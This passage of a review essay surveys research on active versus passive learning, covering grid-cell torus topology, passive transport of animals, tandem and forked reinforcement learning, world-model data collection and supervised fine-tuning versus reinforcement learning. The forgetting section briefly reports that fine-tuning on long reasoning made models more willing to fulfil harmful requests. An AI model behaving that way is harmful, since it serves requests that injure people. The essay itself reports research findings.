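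This regularity suggests that a module's activity should form a torus. One can divide the floor into identical rhombus-shaped tiles, with the same activity at matching points of every tile. When the rat walks off the right-hand edge of a tile, the activity returns to what it was at the left-hand edge, and the other two edges match in the same way. Gluing each edge of a rhombus to the opposite edge makes a torus. Because the activity is the same in every tile, one module is not enough to distinguish the tiles, but several modules with different spacings can be. On a straight track, for example, if one module repeats every 30 cm and another every 40 cm, their combined activity repeats only every 120 cm.

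Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, looked for this torus in three rats. They recorded between 546 and 2,571 neurons at a time while the rats foraged in a square box, ran on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, or slept. They identified six modules, each with 66 to 189 grid cells.

Gardner and colleagues looked for the shape of the activity using a form of persistent homology, which counts holes at many scales and tracks which ones last. They first reduced the cloud of activity, which had 149 dimensions in one module, to the six directions in which its points varied most. The method then places a ball around each point and gradually enlarges the balls, which merge into one shape. Holes appear in this shape and later fill in. Each hole is drawn as a bar whose length shows the range of radii over which the hole lasts.

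Suppose the points lie about 0.2 apart on the surface of a doughnut, whose tube has a radius of 1 and whose central hole has a radius of 2. As the balls grow, the following happens:

- At a radius of about 0.15, the balls cover the surface. All the features of a torus are now present.
- At a radius of 1, the balls fill the tube. The hollow disappears, and so does the loop around the tube.
- At a radius of 2, the balls close the central hole, and the other loop disappears.

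Small gaps between neighbouring points also create holes, but these close almost at once. A torus therefore gives many short bars and four long ones: one for the single piece, two for the loops and one for the hollow.

To find out how long a bar could become by chance, Gardner and colleagues shifted each cell's spikes in time by a random amount, which keeps the cell's own rhythm but breaks its relation to the other cells. While the rats foraged in the box, the four long bars in every module were longer than any bar from 1,000 such shuffles. From the two loops, the researchers calculated two angles, which together give a position on the torus. Most cells fired in a single patch of the torus.

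The floor of the box has no loops, so the topology of the activity differs from that of the space it represents. Any group of cells that fired on a shared lattice would trace out a torus as the rat covered the floor, whether the pattern came from connections among the cells or from their inputs, so finding a torus in the box does not show what produces it. In five of the six modules, a cell's firing depended more closely on the position on the torus than on the rat's position in the box. This comparison favours the torus, though, because Gardner and colleagues calculated the position on it from the cells' own activity.

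The recordings from the track and from sleep are more informative. On the track, the cells' lattices became irregular, but the torus remained and the cells kept roughly the same places on it. A cell's place moved by 31.5 degrees on average between the box and the track, compared with 135.8 degrees when the researchers shuffled the cells' identities. The torus also appeared in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. In one of the two modules where it was missing from slow-wave sleep, it appeared when the researchers analysed only cells that fire in bursts. The other module had only 72 cells, which may have been too few to detect it.

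Gardner and colleagues conclude that connections within the network keep the activity on the torus, because it stayed there during sleep, when neither the room nor the animal's movement could hold it there. They leave open whether learning shapes these connections. The rats had trained in both environments before the recordings, so the result does not show that a rat could develop the torus without moving.

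They computed the shape from firing rates alone, but used the rats' positions to pick out the grid cells and sort them into modules, and excluded cells that also responded strongly to head direction. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* suggests that topology can help identify groups of cells in large recordings, so researchers may not always need the animal's position. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) report in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* that neural oscillations play a key role in whether a torus appears, so a missing torus need not mean that the connections have changed.

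### What happens when someone carries the animal

Winter, Mehlman and colleagues (2015), in *Passive Transport Disrupts Grid Signals in the Parahippocampal Cortex*, moved rats around in a cart so that they travelled without walking. The grid pattern disappeared, although cells that track head direction kept working. Winter and colleagues suggested that the theta rhythm, a brain oscillation of 6 to 10 cycles per second, might explain this. The rhythm varied with speed when the rats walked but not when they were carried, so the grid cells may have lost their information about speed.

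Later work casts doubt on this mechanism. In *Optogenetic pacing of medial septum parvalbumin-positive cells*, Lepperød, Christensen and colleagues (2021) used light to control cells that help set the theta rhythm, which disrupted the timing of grid cells' firing but not its spatial pattern. Kropff and colleagues found that theta frequency follows increases in speed rather than speed itself. These results are not evidence against the finding that the grid pattern disappears.

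One interpretation of these results together is that the torus persists whatever the animal does, and that the animal's own movement is needed only to link the torus to the room. If that link failed, the activity could still travel around the torus, but the same place in the room would match different places on the torus at different times. A map of where a cell fires in the room would then blur, even though the relations among the cells stayed the same.

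*Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* (Peng, Throm and colleagues, 2025) reports that something like this can happen even in animals that walk. Mice left a home base, searched an arena for a lever, pressed it and returned home for food, sometimes in complete darkness. A grid cell's firing maps typically had a correlation of 0.81 between two sessions of ordinary foraging, but only 0.01 between foraging and the task in darkness. Yet pairs of cells that fired together during foraging also tended to do so in the dark, with a correlation of 0.89 across 1,863 pairs.

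During the return journey in darkness, the cells' firing depended mainly on the mouse's distance from the lever. The direction of movement they represented drifted, and this drift predicted which way the mouse went home. The internal structure of the cells' activity therefore helped explain the mouse's errors, although an ordinary map of firing across the arena would have shown little order. preLights' *during hippocampal inactivation grid cells maintain their synchrony* describes a similar result from another experiment, in which blocking hippocampal activity removed the grid pattern but grid cells still fired in synchrony.

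A newer study suggests that carrying an animal does more than break the link between the torus and the room. In *Retrospective Grid Cells in the Medial Entorhinal Cortex Encode Past Paths*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recorded the same neurons while mice explored a box freely and while a motorised car drove them around it. They focused on "retrospective" grid cells, whose firing pattern is clearest when plotted against where the mouse was about 15 cm earlier on its path. They also recorded such cells in light and darkness.

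Darkness and transport in the car both removed most or all of the grid pattern. The relations among cells partly survived in darkness, where they had a correlation of 0.46 with those measured in light. In the car, the relations matched those from free movement no better than chance. The cells were still correlated with one another about as strongly overall, but different pairs fired together.

| Condition | Grid pattern in the surroundings | Relations among cells |
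|---|---|---|
| Wheel-shaped track (Gardner and colleagues) | Distorted | Preserved |
| Sleep (Gardner and colleagues) | Not applicable | Preserved in most modules |
| Homing in darkness (Peng and colleagues) | Lost | Preserved |
| Exploring in darkness (Liu and colleagues) | Mostly lost | Partly preserved |
| Riding in a car (Liu and colleagues) | Lost | No better than chance |

If the last result holds up, the combination is wrong about transport, the condition it was meant to explain. A lack of movement cannot fully explain the result, because the relations survive sleep, when the animal hardly moves. The cause may be conflicting signals, since a carried mouse sees and feels that it is travelling without walking. Liu and colleagues point out that transport changes motor commands, feedback from the limbs, and signals about balance and direction all at once, so their experiment cannot show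 which change matters.

The torus might also have been present but undetected. The cells' tuning to head direction more than doubled during transport, and two cells that prefer the same direction would then tend to fire together even if they were far apart on the torus. Gardner and colleagues left out strongly directional cells partly because such cells might distort the torus. Applying persistent homology to many less directional grid cells in carried animals would be a more direct test.

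Place cells in the hippocampus typically fire in one part of an environment. In Song, Kim and colleagues' *Role of Active Movement in Place-Specific Firing of Hippocampal Neurons*, rats either ran around a circular track or rode around it in a motorised cart. Most cells fired in different places when the rats rode than when they ran, but each pattern stayed the same when the rats travelled that way again. The rats seem to have had a separate stable map for riding, rather than no map. Whether grid cells do something similar is unclear. *Failure to detect entorhinal grid-like signals* used scans of people's brains during passive navigation, but it does little to settle this because it had no active condition for comparison.

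Relations between grid cells measured while an animal forages freely in a box predict the relations between those cells on a familiar track of a different shape. They also predict them at least partly in darkness and usually in sleep, but perhaps not when someone else moves the animal. That possible exception supports the enactive claim that how an animal moves can affect its internal organisation. But like the head-direction ring in sleeping mice, the organisation does not depend on the animal moving at the time.

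### Discovering space from sensations and movements

All these animals had brains shaped by evolution and had moved before the recordings began, but a simulated agent can start with much less. In *Discovering space* (2018), Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues ask how an agent could learn about space from only raw sensations and motor signals, without any information about what either meant.

They build on an idea from the mathematician Henri Poincaré. If a cup slides to the left, an observer can recover the original view by moving the same distance to the left, but no ordinary movement will restore the view if the cup changes colour. Changes in position are special because either the agent or the environment can produce them, and each can cancel the other's. The same movement works whether the object is a cup or a book, so an agent could use it to separate space from the objects in it.

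Laflaquière and colleagues write the agent's experience as

s = φₑ(m)

Here m is the agent's motor state, such as its joint angles, and s is what its sensor registers. The state of the environment, e, includes the positions and colours of objects. The function φ contains everything about the body and the world that determines which sensation each motor state produces. The agent has access to m and s, but not to e or φ. The model leaves out the time it takes to move, so the sensation depends only on the current motor state and environment.

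Each motor state also puts the sensor at a position p relative to the agent's base. This position does not depend on what is in the room, but the agent cannot observe it directly. To learn about space, the agent has to find out which motor states give the same position, which give nearby positions, and which movements cover the same distance in the same direction.

The first two concern topology, and an agent can learn about them in a room that stays still. Suppose two motors slide a camera along a rail, and its position is m₁ + m₂. The settings (1, 3) and (2, 2) both put the camera at 4, so they give the same picture in every room. The settings fill a plane, but the camera's positions form only a line. An agent that represented both settings by the same internal state could generalise between them. If it saw a new object at (1, 3), it would expect to see it at (2, 2) without trying that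 setting. This assumes that different positions sometimes look different, since otherwise the agent could not tell them apart.

Distances are harder to learn. Suppose a single motor moves a camera along a rail, and its settings 0, 1, 2 and 3 put the camera at 0, 1, 3 and 6 cm. The wall is red at 0 cm, blue at 3 cm and green at 6 cm. Going from setting 0 to 2 changes the picture from red to blue, and going from 2 to 3 changes it from blue to green. Both movements cover 3 cm, but an agent couldn't tell this from the pictures. If someone stretched part of the rail and the wall behind it together, each setting would still give the same picture as before.

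Now suppose the wall moves 3 cm to the right. Red is at 3 cm and blue is at 6 cm, so going from setting 2 to setting 3 changes the picture from red to blue. The agent has now produced the same change with two different movements. This is evidence that they cover the same distance, although one match could mislead it if the wall had a repeating pattern. In general, if the environment shifts rigidly from e to e′, and

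φₑ(m₁) = φₑ′(m₁′) and φₑ(m₂) = φₑ′(m₂′)

then, provided that each picture identifies a place on the wall,

p₂ − p₁ = p₂′ − p₁′

The agent can therefore learn which displacements are equal only if its surroundings also move relative to its base.

Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2019), in *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, tested whether a neural network would learn this structure just by learning to predict. The network's encoder turned each motor state into an internal state of three numbers. Another part received the current sensation and the internal states for the current and next motor states, and predicted the next sensation. The training penalised only errors in this prediction, so it did not directly reward an accurate map of space.

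They compared three ways of gathering data, named after the order in which the motors (M) and the environment (E) change:

| Condition | What happens | What the data should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| MEM | The room moves between the agent's two sensations | Neither topology nor distances |
| MM | The room never moves | Topology |
| MME | The room stays still for both sensations and then moves | Topology and distances |

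In the MEM condition, the agent cannot tell how much of a change in sensation came from its own movement. In the MM condition, the network could memorise the sensation at every position and ignore distances. Memorising one room does not work in the MME condition because the room keeps moving, so the network has to combine the current sensation with the effect of the next movement. Ten evenly spaced positions on a line give 100 pairs of starting and ending positions but only 19 different displacements, including staying put, so the network has far fewer cases to learn if it represents equal displacements in the same way.

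Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz report that their agent captured the topology and regular spacing of its sensor's positions. But what they call metric structure is weaker than full knowledge of distance, because they removed any difference that a linear stretch, shear or rotation could explain before comparing the internal states with the true positions. A map that doubled every horizontal distance and left vertical ones unchanged would count as perfect. On that map, two 1 cm steps to the right would be equal, but each would be twice as long as a 1 cm step upwards.

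Their measure of topology is also narrower than the one Gardner and colleagues used. It penalises a network for representing nearby positions by distant internal states, but it does not count loops or hollows. It would hardly penalise a network that folded the rail in half, so that the two ends shared an internal state, even though the network's predictions would be worse.

The agent's designers built in some structure by separating motor signals from sensations. They also gave the encoder only the motor state, so the internal states could not depend on which objects were in the room. This was sensible, since the link between motor state and position does not depend on those objects either, but it means the network did not have to learn that independence.

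An enactivist can still count the result as support, since the network's knowledge of space is knowledge of how movement changes sensation. A representationalist can point out that the result is an internal map whose shape one can measure. The experiment also shows that a learner does not need to choose its movements, because the motor states were random and another agent with the same body could have produced the transitions the network learned from. The network did need to know the motor states, however, whereas the carried kitten had no equivalent information about the movement that changed its view. To learn distances, the network also needed changes that it did not cause.

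The formalism also suggests that such an agent's map should remain accurate in a room full of unfamiliar objects, because each motor state still puts the sensor in the same position. If someone lengthened the agent's arm, the same motor states would put the sensor in different positions, and the map could be wrong in every room. The agent would have to relearn where its movements lead, much as people do when they first reach for something while looking through a prism.

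## Experiments that change who controls the data

An experimenter can copy one artificial learner's complete record, including its actions, into another learner. The second learner has no control over the data but can still see the actions that produced them, which isn't possible with kittens. Control over the data might help a learner because it knows which action led to which result, because its data cover more situations, or because it finds out what happens when it acts on its own mistakes.

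### One player, two networks

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) adapts the kitten carousel to networks that play Atari games. Each network estimates the value of every available action, which is the total reward it can expect after taking it, with later rewards counting for less. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally acts at random to explore.

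In the tandem design, two networks have the same architecture but start from different random weights. Only the active network chooses actions during training. The passive network learns from the same batches of transitions, in the same order and with the same update rule. Those transitions include the actions and rewards, so missing action labels cannot explain any difference between the networks.

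In tests across 57 games, the passive network generally played much worse than the active one. Halfway through training, the two networks assigned the highest value to different actions in more than 75% of recorded states on average. Their estimates tended to be similar for the action the active network would take and to differ for the others. In about 12 games, the passive network greatly overestimated some values, and these errors grew during training.

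Suppose moving left in some position is worth 10 points and moving right is worth 4. The active network nearly always moves left, so the data contain few moves to the right. If the active network mistakenly estimates the right move at 12, it moves right, gets about 4 points, and lowers its estimate. If the passive network makes the same mistake, the active network keeps moving left, so the data rarely include the moves that would correct the error. The passive network then moves right when it is given control.

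Researchers had often blamed such failures on bootstrapping. In bootstrapping, a network uses its own estimate for the next state as part of its training target, so its errors can compound. Ostrovski and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the passive network targets calculated from the active network's estimates. The overestimates disappeared, but the performance gap narrowed only slightly.

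Their forked design is a harder test. One network first learns by playing, and the researchers then copy it. The original stops learning but keeps playing, while the copy trains on the results. The copy starts as a good player, identical to the original, but its performance still collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games. It also collapsed when the copy only had to predict the total reward that followed each recorded action, a task without bootstrapping, even though these predictions became accurate.

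The forked result shows that the problem is more than someone else having produced the data. As the copy's weights change, so does its ranking of actions, but the data do not change in response. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that a network tends to make bad estimates for actions that are rare in its data, and that it needs to act on those estimates to correct them.

*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) repeated the forked experiment and found a somewhat larger role for bootstrapping. On most games, performance fell less when the copy learned from complete returns than when it used the standard bootstrapped rule. The study also tracked the networks' rank, roughly the number of independent directions that their internal states use. But two networks of equal rank could still make different predictions about a rare action.

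The problem is smaller when the training data cover more situations. When the active network acted at random more often, the passive network's score came closer to the active one's. Keeping a larger store of past transitions also helped, but mostly delayed the decline. Training the passive network more on the same data made it worse, so slow learning alone does not explain the gap. The most effective remedy was to train it partly on its own play, which shrank the gap substantially at 10–20% of the training data and removed it at half.

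In another of their experiments, the passive network used the first four of the active network's five layers and learned only the last one. It played as well as the active network, so passive data were enough to learn how to use a representation that the active network had acquired by playing. Ostrovski and colleagues suggest that a network with fewer adjustable weights has less scope for bad guesses. An enactivist might instead infer that a network has to act to acquire a good representation. To tell these explanations apart, one could freeze four passively trained layers and let a new output layer learn through play. If the network played well, the passive representation would have been good enough.

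### Mistakes that someone else's data leave out

In the original tandem experiment, the passive network contributes no data. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which both networks play, one contributing 90% of the data and the other 10%, and both train on the same batches of pooled data. Across 55 Atari games, the network that played less did significantly worse. The coverage of the data cannot explain this, because both networks had the same data. However, that data contained more about the situations that the more active network's choices led to.

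Lin and colleagues also trained groups of ten networks that shared their data equally. The members typically did worse than a network that learned alone, but better than the network that contributed 10% of the data in the pairs. Since each member of a group also contributed 10%, they think the greater variety of the other 90% helped. Both the coverage of the data and a network's correction of its own errors therefore seem to matter.

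World models ought to be less vulnerable, because the probability that an action has a certain result does not depend on who takes it. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, tested this on 31 simulated tasks with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy on sequences the model generates. Agents that learned from another agent's records generally did worse than the agent that had gathered them, and their world models made larger errors on the paths these agents took. In one maze, places along the final route of the agent that gathered the data had a median of 650 visits in the data, compared with 54.5 along the route of an agent trained on the complete record and 37 along the route of an agent that received the data in their original order.

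In a further experiment, a passive agent received an exact copy of the active agent's world model at every step of training, so only their policies could differ. The performance gap between the two agents became very small in a task where a one-legged robot hops, but remained large in some tasks with a four-legged robot. This counts against explaining an agent by its world model alone. Measuring the geometry of the two world models would have revealed no difference, even where one agent performed much worse. The agents differed in their policies, which are also inside them, but finding out how much this mattered required letting them act.

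Chen and colleagues found two ways to reduce the gap. They first trained the passive agent on data from an agent that sought out situations its world model could not yet predict. This worked well on many tasks, but on the hardest ones it filled the data with irrelevant situations, and a mixture of exploration and ordinary practice worked better. They also let the passive agent collect 2,000 more steps whenever its world model's error on its own paths was more than 1.35 times its error on stored ones. This added data averaged 5.67% of the size of the stored data and largely restored performance.

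Data from the second half of the active agent's training, when it was already skilled, gave worse results than data from the whole of its training. A skilled agent rarely gets into the situations that a less skilled one has to get out of. Exploration covers many of these situations but isn't targeted at the ones a particular learner will meet, which the learner reaches directly through its own play.

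### Learning to experiment from records

Lampinen and colleagues' agents learned to experiment by imitating an expert. The conditions were much more favourable to passive learning than those in the Atari experiments, so the two sets of results do not necessarily conflict. The expert tried every variable before pursuing a goal, so the records covered the alternatives, and the agents did not have to estimate the value of actions that the expert never took. They also received a practically unlimited supply of short episodes, each with new causal relations.

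Lampinen and colleagues found that the agents did more than repeat a fixed routine. In a version with ten variables, only five mattered in any episode, and a cue marked which ones. The expert tested only those five. When the cue marked a combination that had never occurred in training, the agents still tested each relevant variable once and ignored the rest.

In a harder task, an agent had to discover whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. It could use a magic wand to make an object unique in one of these ways, then pick up an object and see whether it was rewarded. Agents learned this less readily from actions alone than when they also had to predict short explanations, such as a statement that shape was the relevant feature. In another version, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so an agent could not tell from the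 rewards which feature mattered. Agents trained to predict explanations about one feature, such as shape or texture, later generalised by choosing objects according to that feature.

The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. They gave it four worked examples in which only two of the three features mattered, then a problem in which the third mattered. It could solve the new problem if the examples included explanations or reasoning, but not if they showed only actions and results.

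The benefit in these experiments came from action labels, an expert who covered the alternatives and, in the harder tasks, explanations. The learners did not correct their own errors during training. Lampinen and colleagues limit their claim to small causal systems without cycles, but they still expect active training to produce more robust strategies in general.

*Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data* (2026) reports that transformers trained on records of other agents' interactions benefited more when the data indicated whether a novice or an expert was acting. A learner can receive this additional kind of label without acting.

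People seem to gain from choosing their own tests. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) reports that active exploration helped adults learn rules in which an effect requires several causes together. The advantage here is that learners can collect data relevant to their current hypothesis. Someone who suspects that two switches must both be on can try that combination immediately, while a record of someone else's tests may not include it.

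### Robots that need help partway through

In their position paper *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that systems that learn by observation have no built-in way to decide which data to acquire next. A robot could have a built-in way to decide this even if someone else gives the demonstrations.

*RECALL* (Karli and Fitzgerald, 2026) used a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model controlled a simulated robot in ten household-style tasks and succeeded in 59.8% of attempts. A separate system used the model's output probabilities to estimate when the model needed help. The researchers restored the simulation to the first such moment in an attempt and recorded an expert completing the task from there. For comparison, they recorded the same number of demonstrations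 that started from the beginning of the same tasks.

The researchers then trained the model on its original data together with one of the new sets. It succeeded in 72.4% of 500 attempts with demonstrations from uncertain states, compared with 60.2% with demonstrations from the beginning, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0001). The extra demonstrations from the beginning had barely improved performance. The scores come from the best saved version of each model, so they may overstate both models' performance. The advantage of demonstrations from uncertain states was also smaller when the researchers kept the original scaling of the robot's inputs and movements.

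The name "active data collection" could mislead, because an expert performed all the new actions and the robot's policy determined only where the demonstrations began. Both datasets contained action labels and the same number of demonstrations of the same tasks, so the benefit came from covering states in which the robot was likely to go wrong. The robot learned to correct its errors without having to discover the corrections itself. Recording demonstrations from every uncertain state in an attempt gave 68.4%, which was not significantly different from recording only from the first.

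The model still needed the old data. When the researchers trained it only on demonstrations from uncertain states, its success rate fell to 28.4%. On the five tasks in those demonstrations, the rate was 0.4%, presumably in part because the recordings began partway through a task and seldom showed how to start it. Keeping the weight changes very small prevented most of the forgetting but also most of the learning, and the success rate was 62.8%.

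### World models that ignore the action

Training a world model on expert demonstrations can cause a different problem. If the expert always moves a robot's gripper left from a certain position, the model can predict the next image perfectly without using the action. Given a command to move right, it may still predict a move to the left. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (Bateman, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes models that show the robot approaching success whatever command they receive.

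Their measure of what data reveal about actions is the mutual information between the action A and the next state S′, given the current state S:

I(A; S′ | S)

This is the average amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the next state. Suppose the gripper always moves exactly as commanded. If the data contain equal numbers of left and right moves from a given position, the action provides 1 bit of information about the next state. If 99% of the moves are to the left, it provides about 0.08 bits, and if all of them are, it provides none. Collecting a hundred times as much data with the same proportion of left and right moves would not raise these amounts.

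Bateman and colleagues prove that a world model's advantage from using the action, averaged over a distribution of states and actions, cannot exceed the mutual information under that distribution. The theorem does not rule out correct predictions about actions outside the distribution. A model that already assumed that right is the reverse of left could predict a right move after seeing only left moves. Without such an assumption, it has no more basis for that prediction than the restricted model, which gives a failure symbol for any action the agent never takes.

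Action Influence Maximization (AIM) gives a data-gathering policy a reward with two parts. The first favours transitions whose action was rare in earlier data but is easy to identify from its result. For example, if an action had a probability of 0.1 in the data but one could infer it from its result with a probability of 0.9, this part is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If the result gives no clue to the action, this part is 0. The second part favours states that are rare in the data.

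The main test was a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. The researchers had each world model predict 33 steps ahead and measured how much of the gripper and the block it placed correctly, with 1 as a perfect score. Scores for "both" are the lower of the gripper and block scores. The test movements came from a weak learner, a policy that pushed the block away from the goal, and a mixture of the two.

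| Training episodes | Weak learner: gripper | Weak learner: both | Mixture: both | Pushing away: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 expert | 0.267 | 0.203 | 0.378 | 0.147 |
| 300,000 expert | 0.275 | 0.224 | 0.432 | 0.198 |
| 3,000 expert + 500 AIM | 0.485 | 0.344 | 0.411 | 0.165 |

A hundredfold increase in expert data barely improved predictions of the weak learner's gripper, while 500 AIM episodes improved them a lot. But passive data still helped in some other cases. On the mixture, the model with 300,000 expert episodes matched the AIM model within the margin of error, and it did somewhat better when the policy pushed the block away. The headline claim that AIM needs about 85 times less data therefore applies to the gripper, not to every aspect of prediction.

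Several results suggest that AIM helps mainly by covering the effects of actions, and less by correcting a particular learner's errors. The same 500 episodes improved a model trained on a different set of 3,000 demonstrations by 36% on the weak learner's combined score. AIM did not need to update the reward as new data arrived, since a version that never did so scored 10% higher on the same measure. In a simpler world of four rooms, random actions gave the best data when they started from every possible point, but much worse data when they started from one fixed point. Once someone has gathered suitable data, another learner can use them passively.

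*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) proposes a similar design for language models that operate websites. The model starts from states in an expert's record, such as a page in a flight booking, and tries actions the expert didn't take. It learns from the resulting pages and error messages without any reward. The model's choices add outcomes missing from the expert's record, although that record still determines where the model starts.

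### Copying answers or practising

Developers adapt language models in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers it is given, one word or word fragment at a time. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. In a common method, the model writes several answers to each question, and each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

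Chu and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, and concluded that supervised fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. According to *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026), supervised fine-tuning lowered performance by 8–80% when the researchers changed the conditions, while reinforcement learning raised it by 3–61%. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning also did consistently better for legal translation, and cites a study of medical questions in which it was 8 points more accurate on unfamiliar data.

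These comparisons change more than who writes the answers, because reinforcement learning usually involves more answers per question and also penalises bad ones. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that the length of training matters too. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 20,480 of a larger model's solutions to mathematical problems, each including a long record of reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model's mathematics had improved but its other abilities had improved little or got worse, as earlier work had found. After eight passes, its score had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on a set of difficult science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming problems.

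The model therefore generalised without practising on its own answers. Even training on a number game raised its science score to 53.0%, which suggests that it learned general habits such as checking and backtracking. But training on poor solutions reduced its programming score to 20.4%, and weaker models tended to copy the length of the reasoning without improving much.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared the two methods more directly by controlling the amount of data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct answer per question did worse, but reinforcement learning had used eight answers per question. Fine-tuning on as many correct answers as reinforcement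 learning had used, about 39,000, nearly closed the gap, and adding about 98,000 incorrect answers to match the total closed it completely.

Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the incorrect answers, so they did not teach it to avoid mistakes. Hou and colleagues suggest that these answers contained useful intermediate steps. They also used another model to label the methods in the answers, and identified 138. Larger data sets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often on other tasks. This is good evidence that coverage accounts for much of the advantage usually credited to reinforcement learning.

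This is weaker evidence that practice is unnecessary. The best data set led to better generalisation than reinforcement learning itself, but 90% of its answers came from a copy of the model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, and the other 10% came from a stronger model. This resembles tandem learning, in that one model practised and another studied its answers, but here the passive learner succeeded. Its task was also easier in one respect, because it had to reproduce answers, whereas the passive Atari network had to estimate the value of moves that hardly appeared in its data.

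Some of the measured differences may also have little to do with reasoning. In the experiments with one answer per question, the model trained on the stronger model's answers scored 1.1% on a test where most questions have ten options and guessing would score about 10%. It probably often failed to give its answer in the format the scoring program expected, which is a more superficial failure to generalise. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) surveys similar problems, including methods that appeared to beat supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning only because of bugs in the training software. After researchers fixed the bugs, the simple sequence did best.

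### What fine-tuning makes a model forget

Training a model on a new task can make it lose old abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) report that reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning when both do equally well on the new task. They attribute this to reinforcement learning changing the model's original answers on the new task less than supervised fine-tuning does.

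Suppose a model solves a problem with algebra 30% of the time, with a diagram 10% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. If training only removes the wrong answers, the model will use algebra 75% of the time and a diagram 25% of the time. If the model learns to copy a teacher who always draws a diagram, it will always draw one too. Both trained models are always correct, but they differ in their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The divergence is ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92 for the model trained by removing wrong answers and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 for the one that copies the teacher.

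Reinforcement learning tends towards the first kind of solution because it starts from answers that the model already gives. This benefit comes from disturbing existing behaviour less, so it is separate from the benefits of action labels, coverage and error correction. It could help explain why Hou and colleagues got better generalisation from answers by a tuned copy of the same model than from those of a stronger one, although they measured performance on other tasks rather than forgetting.

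By contrast, Karli and Fitzgerald used their robot's own uncertainty to select new training states, but an expert supplied the actions. The states were few, and when the robot trained on them without its old data, it forgot most of what it could do. Letting a learner influence its data therefore does not protect against forgetting if the data leave out too much. Ren and colleagues found a more selective loss when they used supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning. Their models reasoned better but became more willing to fulfil harmful requests, and this increase was much smaller when the researchers removed the reasoning from the training data.

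Hou et al. and Ren et al. compare test scores and written answers, which do not measure how much the models' internal geometry changed. Forgetting could mean that training rearranged the internal states, or that the states are much as before but now lead to different outputs. To distinguish these, one could give the same unrelated questions to the original model and to versions trained in each way on matched amounts of data, then check whether each question's internal state kept the same nearest neighbours. If the neighbours stayed the same while the answers got worse, the representation's geometry alone could not predict the decline.

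## Whether measurements made beforehand predict behaviour in use

If researchers can understand a representation by itself, they should be able to measure a finished model and predict how it will behave once its outputs start to affect its inputs. Such predictions would be useful because testing a robot takes many slow attempts, while running a model on stored pictures is quick.

### Comparing what robots see with how they move

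In *Sensorimotor Alignment*, Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026) propose a measurement of this kind. They start from the Platonic representation hypothesis and treat movement as another view of the same reality that pictures and text describe. They expect a model that is good at controlling a robot to represent two scenes similarly when the scenes call for similar movements. For example, a cup on a bare table and a sponge in a cluttered sink may look very different but require almost the same reach.

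They used recordings of robots that people had steered by remote control, in most cases 6,000 episodes from a robot with one arm. The calculation has three steps:

1. Give the model one image from each episode, together with the written instruction, and record its internal state.
2. Take the path of the robot's gripper over the next few moments of the recording, including its position, its angle and how far it is open.
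3. For each episode, find the ten others with the most similar internal states and the ten with the most similar paths, allowing for differences in speed.

The score is a weighted and normalised measure of how much the two lists overlap. No model moves a robot during scoring. Xie and colleagues then compared the scores with how often the models succeeded when controlling a robot.

| Models | Number | Where they acted | Correlation with success |
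|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language-action models | 12 | Simulated arm | 0.72 |
| Vision-language models before robot training | 8 | Simulated arm, after robot training | 0.68 |
| World action models, which build on video generators | 6 | Simulated pair of arms | 0.72 |
| Real-robot policies | 5 | Real arms | 0.83 |

For the eight vision-language models, scores on ordinary questions about images correlated only weakly with later success (−0.15). The comparison with movement therefore seems to measure something that tests of vision do not.

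The highest correlation in the table is also the least reliable. It comes from comparing paths over 110 steps, a length the researchers chose while exploring the data. Over the 7 steps they had specified in advance, the correlation was 0.43, which could easily be due to chance with five models. The evidence from the 12 vision-language-action models is stronger, but five belong to one family, and without that family the correlation falls to 0.53 and is no longer statistically significant. There are also clear exceptions. The model with the lowest score succeeded in 47.9% of its attempts, more often than four models with higher scores.

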